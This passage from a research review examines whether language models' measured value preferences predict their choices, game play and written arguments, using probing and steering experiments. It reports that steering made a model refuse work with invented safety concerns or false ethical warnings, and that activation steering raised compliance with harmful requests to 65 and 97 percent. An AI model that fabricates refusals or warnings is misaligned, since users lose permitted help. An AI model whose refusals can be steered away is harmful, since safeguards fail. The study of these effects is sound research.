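Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that required the models to use tools. These tests were much smaller, with 1,325 attempts per group on one set of tasks and 400 on the other. Chance alone could produce differences of a few percentage points, so the tests would not have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

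### From choice tests to games

In the experiments on donations and writing, a preference had to compete mainly with the model's tendency to be helpful. Games set a model's preferences against each other. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open models a battery of 15 choice tests, mostly adapted from behavioural economics, and had them play three games with a scripted partner. They describe what a model values in both settings with the same formula:

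U = θ_m × [(1 − θ_a) × X + θ_a × Y] − θ_eq × |X − Y| + θ_env × E

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. θ_m is the weight on money, θ_a is the share of that weight given to the partner, θ_eq is the dislike of inequality and θ_env is the weight on the environment. (They also divide everything by 10, which does not change the order of outcomes.)

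In one game, two players each receive ten tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. If only money matters, a model that gives weight only to its own payoff (θ_a = 0) should contribute nothing, and one that weights both players' payoffs equally (θ_a = 0.5) should contribute everything.

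A model that contributes four tokens in the game might have intermediate preferences, or it might be playing badly. To avoid counting mistakes as differences in values, Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences together with several kinds of imperfect play, including short-sighted planning, repeating the previous move and occasional random choices.

Preferences estimated from the choice tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but preferences and habits of play estimated from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The games have more in common with each other than with the tests. In each, the model picks a number from 0 to 10 and is given the rule its partner follows, so some of this success may come from stable habits of play as well as stable preferences.

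In most of the games, Abels and colleagues gave the models one of 24 descriptions of what an agent should value, such as its own earnings or the environment. In the rest, they gave no description. The study therefore tests how consistently models apply assigned values at least as much as it tests values they acquired in training. Choices in the tests did not reliably predict behavior in the games, even though the same description was present in both and was a known common cause. A model's choices and arguments could therefore match weakly even if they have a common cause and measurement error is not the reason for the mismatch.

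### Rankings from chat answers

Researchers can also measure values from text and check whether those values predict other text. One example is *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a forum post by Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), who call it an interim note. They used a dataset of various models' answers to 43,960 questions. Each question sets two of 3,302 values against each other, and graders scored the answers from 0 to 6 on both values.

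Hua and colleagues treat each answer as a contest between the two values and fit a strength for every value, allowing for questions whose wording favours one side. The chance that value A beats value B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

They fitted the strengths to 90 percent of the questions and used them to predict the winners in the rest. The predictions were right 88.1 percent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 percent for GPT-4o and 62.4 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

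Some of this success may reflect priorities that most models share, since the list includes values such as "ethical negligence" that nearly any model would avoid. Refusals can also distort a ranking. In one example, a volunteer asked how police recover deleted files in a child abuse case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to help and scored 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". This counts as a win for legal justice in the ranking, although the model probably declined out of caution about giving such advice.

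In a further test, Hua and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, to study longer conversations. One model converses with another, and an automated grader then scores how far the tested model's replies embody each of two values. The test covered 20 pairs of values and four models whose rankings had predicted held-out answers well. The value with the higher strength scored higher more often than chance would predict.

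The size of the gap between two values' scores seemed to matter, since the rankings were less successful for GPT-4.1 mini, whose gaps tended to be smaller. For example, both GPT-4.1 mini and Grok-4 ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but GPT-4.1 mini did so by 1.73 points and Grok-4 by 7.10. Under the formula, these gaps mean chances of about 85 percent and 99.9 percent of choosing dramatic craft. But the pairs were selected because the rankings predicted strong preferences and large differences between models, so we can't tell from this result how well the method would work on ordinary pairs.

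Hua and colleagues also checked whether, of two models, the one that prefers a value more strongly in the ranking also favours it more in conversation. Most of the earlier studies lack this comparison. The difference carried over for some pairs of models but not for others, so some rankings contain information about a particular model beyond the priorities that most models share.

The rankings did not predict refusals. Hua and colleagues took questions that models might refuse and reworded them to appeal to a model's preferred values, for example by giving Grok-4 an academic reason for wanting offensive material. Overall, the rewording did not make the models more willing to answer. The one exception, for Grok-4 on a set of questions written by Claude, could easily be chance given how many comparisons they made. Hua and colleagues suggest that training has given the models something like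 fixed rules about refusals, which override their other values.

### When a preference carries over

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the tasks give preferences very different opportunities to affect the answer.

| Task | How a preference could affect the answer | Similarity to the measurement | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation advice | decides the recommendation | very high | strong |
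| "Random" picks | decides the pick | high | strong, but weak with a coin |
| Long conversations | affects what the replies say | moderate | above chance for large gaps |
| Games | affects each move | moderate | inconsistent |
| Reading questions | only through mistakes or effort | low | under 1 point |
| Competition entries | only through effort | low | none found |

Job Offer is missing from the table because it has no separate measurement of the preference.

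The random picks give the clearest evidence that opportunity matters, because Betley and colleagues added the tools without changing the activities or the ratings. The harder it was for GPT-5.5 to adjust the result, the less its preferences predicted the picks. They found something similar when coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models and from Anthropic, but this bias disappeared when it was told to load only the data needed for a fair assessment.

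In both Donation Bet and the writing competition, the model's answer affects where money goes, but one experiment found a large effect and the other found none. Either of two differences could explain this. In Donation Bet, the model can direct the money by giving a different number, and no one can easily show that the number is wrong, whereas in the competition it would have to write a better entry and beat the other contestants. Donation Bet also offers a choice between a good and a bad cause, while both outcomes in the competition are usually good. Offering the competition's outcomes as prizes in Donation Bet would show which difference matters more.

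Preferences also carry over better to tasks that resemble the original measurement, though few of these studies isolate this effect. Advice about a donation, for example, is both closer to the elicitation than a reading test is and easier for a preference to influence. The games are better evidence that similarity matters, because a preference could affect every move and the choice tests still predicted them poorly. Earlier questionnaire studies found that models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour, but they used broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares these traits with questions about the intention to do one particular thing, which predict what people do much better.

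The effect of a preference's strength depends on the task. Larger gaps in preference seemed to make Hua and colleagues' predictions more reliable, but larger differences in utility had no effect in the writing competition. A strong preference apparently has little effect on an answer unless the task allows it to change the content.

A model writing an argument decides which considerations to include, how to present them and where to put them, so its preferences have many opportunities to affect the text. The weak correlations that Nair and Wang found are therefore unlikely to result from a lack of opportunity. Weak preferences are a more plausible reason, because Nair and Wang's profiles cover 301 values and a model may have no strong preference among most of them. They could test this by recomputing the correlations using only the values that rank clearly above or below the rest in a model's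 choices. If agreement rises by much more than the reduction in noise would explain, a forced-choice test could still help predict how a model treats the few values it favours or disfavours most.

Job Offer also suggests a better test of whether choices predict arguments. Researchers could find models that consistently choose disclosure in dilemmas like Emma's and others that consistently choose silence. They would then ask each model for research on how people fare after telling others about a serious illness, without asking for advice or mentioning values. If the first group cited more studies that favour disclosure, or summarised the same studies in a way more favourable to disclosure, the models' choices would have predicted a slant in text that was supposed to be neutral.

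## Evidence from internal states and from steering

Agreement between a model's choices and its arguments does not show that they have a common cause. Researchers have to examine or change the model's internal states to look for one.

### What would show a common cause

Each layer of a language model represents every token in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple predictor trained on these activations to test what information they contain. If a probe can predict, before the model answers, whether the model will choose disclosure in Emma's dilemma, then the activations contain information about the choice, but the model may not use that information. The activations might only represent that the dilemma is about illness, and the probe could predict the choice from that if the model usually chooses disclosure in such cases.

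Steering means changing a model's behaviour on purpose, by instructions or by altering its activations or weights. For example, a probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and researchers can add a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it runs. If this changes the model's choices and adding an equal amount of a random direction does not, the probe's direction can influence choices, but the model may still rely on something else when it isn't being steered.

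A convincing test of whether choices and arguments have a common cause would combine the two methods. A direction learned only from a model's choices about privacy should predict how favourably the model treats privacy when it argues about new dilemmas. Adding that direction to the model's internal states should move both its choices and its arguments towards privacy. Other values should change much less. Otherwise the direction might represent something broader, such as a willingness to agree with the user.

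### A probe for preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in Google's Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model pairs of tasks, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests, and let it choose which one to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then showed the model each task by itself and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt:

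predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted w and b on 4,000 tasks with ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the probe is less likely to fit noise.

On 1,000 new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867. When the researchers left a topic out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation was still 0.834. For a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872. The probe received activations from one task at a time, so it could not have detected a choice the model had already made.

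A probe could do well just by recognising the kinds of task that the model likes. To check this, the researchers trained a similar predictor on the output of a separate model that only encodes a text's meaning. This predictor did worse than the probe, especially on new topics. In an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a small text encoder scored 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe.

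Changing the model's preferences is a harder test of the probe. When a prompt said "You adore cheese" or stated another like or dislike, changes in the probe's scores for tasks on that subject closely matched changes in the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). In another test, the prompts were ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about the character's interests. The probe ranked the task matching that interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. These results are hard to explain by task content alone, although the prompt also changed.

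Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma play characters with different preferences. An evil character's utilities correlated with the default assistant's at −0.146, but predictions from the probe trained on the assistant correlated with the evil character's utilities at 0.243, so the probe did more than predict what the assistant would like. The 0.243 correlation is weak, however, and the earlier report found −0.16 for what seems to be the same character. The result may depend on details such as which layer and token the researchers use.

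If the newer result holds, it poses a difficulty for the single-profile hypothesis, because the assistant and the evil character would share part of an internal mechanism and still have opposed preferences. Choices and arguments could likewise come from one mechanism and still disagree, if a request for arguments changes the role the model adopts.

### From choices to text

The steering results are stronger, at least for Gemma. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. At a strength of 6 percent of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 percent of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1 percent of the time. Steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions had no effect.

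The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percent on pairs where the model was undecided. The choice of layer may explain the difference, because the effect peaked at layer 23 in the newer experiments, while the earlier probe came from layer 31. Steering did not work on Qwen-3.5-122B, so the direction in that model is only a predictor for now.

The direction also affects how Gemma rates tasks. In the earlier report, adding it changed the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good" in two of three rating formats. But this worked only when the researchers applied it to the end of the prompt or to the answer. Applying it to the tokens of the task, as they had done for choices, had no noticeable effect on ratings.

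The evidence on written text is mixed. The earlier report found no strong effect on open-ended answers, though the sample was small. The newer paper gives examples in which Gemma turns down work as beneath it when the direction is added, and cites invented safety concerns to refuse requests when the direction is subtracted. Adding the direction also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent.

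The most relevant experiment concerns ethical warnings. In one prompt, a routine business request conceals that a finance chief is tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the direction to the part about the tip-off suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise give. Subtracting it from the corresponding part of harmless versions led Gemma to warn about nonexistent problems 49 percent of the time. When a neutral passage of similar length was altered instead, the rate of false warnings was 2 percent. The experiment used only nine scenarios, but this control makes it unlikely that the intervention simply made Gemma more prone to give warnings in general.

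A direction learned only from choices can therefore change which considerations a model raises in writing, which is some of the best evidence that choices and arguments share a mechanism. But the direction seems to represent whether something is good or bad overall, not how much privacy or honesty matters. It also distinguishes true statements from false ones, with average scores 1.9 standard deviations apart. A model that puts privacy first and a model that puts honesty first could both have such a direction. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that choices and arguments draw on the same overall evaluation of tasks than to the claim that they give each value the same weight.

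### Before and after the answer

Chetvergov and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the models in STONIC. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and while the model wrote its answer. The table gives the probes' median test scores for instruction-tuned models.

| Task | Score | End of prompt | During answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | rank correlation | 0.813 | 0.874 |
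| Forced choice | balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.772 |
| Values in free answer | rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.314 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two possible outcomes, so guessing would score 0.5.

During the answer, the activations also represent the words the model has already written, and a probe can use those words to identify the decision. The higher scores at that stage are therefore not evidence of what caused the answer. Chetvergov and colleagues make the same point.

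The scores at the end of the prompt are more useful because they show that a choice is partly predictable before the model writes anything. They still don't show that the model has evaluated the options. A comparison with a text encoder, like the one done for Gemma, would show how much of the 0.725 score comes from the wording of the dilemma.

The researchers also trained probes on activations from the answers in one dataset and tested them on another. Scores were 0.773 higher than a shuffled-label baseline for ratings and 0.263 higher for free answers, but 0.121 lower for choices. They conclude that models' internal representations of choices are more specific to each dataset.

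A simpler explanation may be that the probes had to predict which action a model chose. The letter in the model's answer would not be enough to predict this, because every pair of actions appeared in both orders. That would explain why accuracy reached only 0.772 even after the model had stated its choice. It could also explain the failure to transfer, because "the first action", unlike a rating, does not mean the same thing in both datasets. The first action in DailyDilemmas is to act and the second is not to, but both actions in a MoralChoice scenario can involve doing something. A probe that predicts "the first action" in one dataset may therefore have learned nothing that applies to the other.

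These tests train a probe on one dataset and apply it to another, but always within the same task. To find out whether choices and free answers have a common cause, it is more important to test whether a probe trained on choices predicts the values in free answers, or the reverse. The recorded activations should allow this test if the probes for both tasks predict the same thing, such as support for privacy.

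### Steering by instruction

The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it what to prioritise, but the effect of such instructions is hard to control precisely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using medical decisions in which a model can diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. They asked four models for the probability of disease and, separately, for a decision. They then estimated the penalties for false positives, false negatives and deferrals that best explained the decisions.

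Without the option to defer, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose the disease when

probability of disease > cost of false positive / (cost of false positive + cost of false negative)

If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for diagnosis is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. A model that diagnoses only above 50 percent weights the two errors equally, regardless of how its written answers compare them.

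The costs estimated from each model's decisions explained 61 to 82 percent of those decisions, while the costs the models reported in general terms explained only 24 to 58 percent. The comparison favours the estimates because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, and some models deferred in nearly every case, which is an easy pattern to fit. Even so, 24 percent is below the 33 percent expected from guessing at random among three options.

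When the prompt specified the costs to use, the models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, the costs implied by its decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning effort and 25 percent with minimal effort.

Another intervention shows why instructions are a poor way to isolate a cause. The researchers told the models the true probability of disease, which should have changed only their beliefs, but the models also behaved as though deferring had become less desirable. Similarly, an instruction to prioritise privacy might change a model's estimate of the risk of disclosure, the weight it gives that risk, or simply how closely it follows the prompt. Yamin and colleagues did not analyse written arguments, so their experiment does not show whether arguments would respond to instructions in the same way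 as choices.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's existing preferences make it harder to steer. It used 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people, such as whether a bank should debit a customer's account without consent to correct a cashier's mistake and save the cashier's job. A model first judged whether an action was acceptable, then judged it again from the perspective of a character who recognised two conflicting values but gave priority to one.

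The researchers measured steerability as the distance a model moved divided by the distance it could have moved in that direction. Suppose 0 means always favouring safety, 1 means always favouring self-esteem, and a model starts at 0.3. If the safety-minded character moves it to 0.1, its steerability towards safety is 0.2/0.3, or 67 percent. If the other character moves it to 0.8, its steerability towards self-esteem is 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent.

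Lee and colleagues conclude that a strong preference for one value makes it harder to steer a model towards the opposing one. Across value pairs and models, they found a correlation of −0.243 between initial preferences and the difference in steerability, which accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. The correlation was much stronger within the Qwen models (−0.629) and the Llama models (−0.547), but not significant within the Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 models. The steerability measure is also imprecise for models with strong preferences. A model that starts at 0.05 has so little room to move towards safety that one or two changed answers can greatly alter its score.

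The models wrote out their reasoning before each judgement, but the steerability measure uses only their answers (yes, no or ambiguous). Scoring which value the reasoning favoured would show whether a preference that is hard to steer in judgements is also hard to steer in arguments.

### Changing weights and value vectors

*Geometry of Values*, an ICML 2026 paper, changes a model's weights instead of its instructions. Its dataset contains 12,000 two-option dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against each other. The researchers trained a model to favour one value and subtracted its old weights from the new ones to get a task vector. They then removed the part of this vector that reflected general instruction-following and used the rest to produce a model with the opposite preference.

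That removal matters because training on thousands of similar questions also teaches a model how to answer them. Before training, the small Llama models in the study strongly favoured the first option, and training removed this bias. The abstract reports results only for forced choices. If the models with opposite preferences also wrote different arguments, without any training on arguments, that would be good evidence that their choices and arguments have a common cause.

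Two other studies change a model's internal processing and measure the effects on both ratings and text. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) alters individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. It then tests the altered models with a 40-item questionnaire about Schwartz's values and with 100 questions for each of four broad groups of values, which the models answer in writing. The score for the written answers measures how strongly a value is present, not whether the text supports that value.

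Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) provide more detailed evidence in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. The team, which overlaps with the one behind Value Portrait, collected models' responses to more than 26,000 real user queries and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the responses by whether they expressed a given value. To get a vector for that value, they subtracted the average activations for responses without it from the average for responses with it. They computed one vector from ordinary responses and another from responses given when the model was prompted to prioritise the value.

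They then added each vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured the effect in several tasks. The table shows the average change across Schwartz's ten values in English.

| Vector added | Questionnaire ratings (6-point scale) | Free answers to the questionnaire (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary responses | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| From prompted responses | +2.44 | +1.12 |
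| Ordinary, without its overlap with prompted | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, without its overlap with ordinary | +1.31 | +0.52 |

The vectors also made written responses to dilemmas express the target value more strongly. In a set of text-based games, the power vector increased power-seeking and the benevolence vector reduced it. A vector derived from free text can therefore shift ratings, writing and actions the same way, as we would expect if they had a common cause.

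However, the vector may represent a value's subject matter more than a preference for that value. A model steered towards achievement might mention success more often and rate questionnaire items about success higher, just as it might if the prompt kept mentioning success. The intervention was also strong. Han and colleagues used the largest strength that kept the drop in score on a general knowledge test below five points, and they chose the layer for its effect on the questionnaire. To show that a model normally uses the direction, they could remove it and check whether the model's usual preferences weaken in both ratings and text.

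The last two rows of the table also suggest that ratings and text depend on partly different mechanisms. Removing the overlap reduced the effect of the vector from ordinary responses by 88 percent on ratings but only 45 percent on free answers. Averaged over five languages, the reductions were 73 and 51 percent. Part of what helps a model express a value in ordinary text apparently has less effect on its ratings. This comparison is tentative because the averaged results may differ greatly between values.

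The vectors from prompted responses also shared a component that seemed to represent compliance with instructions. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 13.3 to 97.2 percent when the prompt encouraged compliance. This gives more reason to doubt experiments that state a model's values in the prompt, such as the one by Bilgin and colleagues, because greater obedience could shift choices and arguments together.

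### Both outputs under one intervention

The studies differ in which outputs they measured after each intervention:

| Study | Intervention | Choices or ratings | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | direction learned from task choices | task choices | refusals, ethical warnings and other open answers |
| Han and colleagues | directions learned from text | questionnaire and Value Portrait ratings, actions in games | free answers, responses to dilemmas |
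| *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* | altered neurons | questionnaire | answers to questions about values |
| Yamin and colleagues | instructions | medical decisions | none |
| Lee and colleagues | character descriptions | judgements of actions | reasoning not scored for steerability |
| *Geometry of Values* | altered weights | dilemma choices | none reported |

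None of these experiments reports both forced choices and arguments about the same moral dilemmas under the same intervention, and no other published experiment appears to. The first two come closest. Gilg and colleagues used one direction for both choices and text, but on different prompts and at different layers. Han and colleagues steered written responses to dilemmas but did not pair them with forced choices.

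A negative result from such an experiment would be informative only if the intervention could affect writing at all. Suppose a privacy vector changed a model's choices in dilemmas like Emma's but not its arguments about them. This would be strong evidence for separate task profiles if the same vector changed how the model wrote about privacy elsewhere, such as in a product review. If the vector changed no writing, the researchers might only have found a direction that affects which option the model selects.
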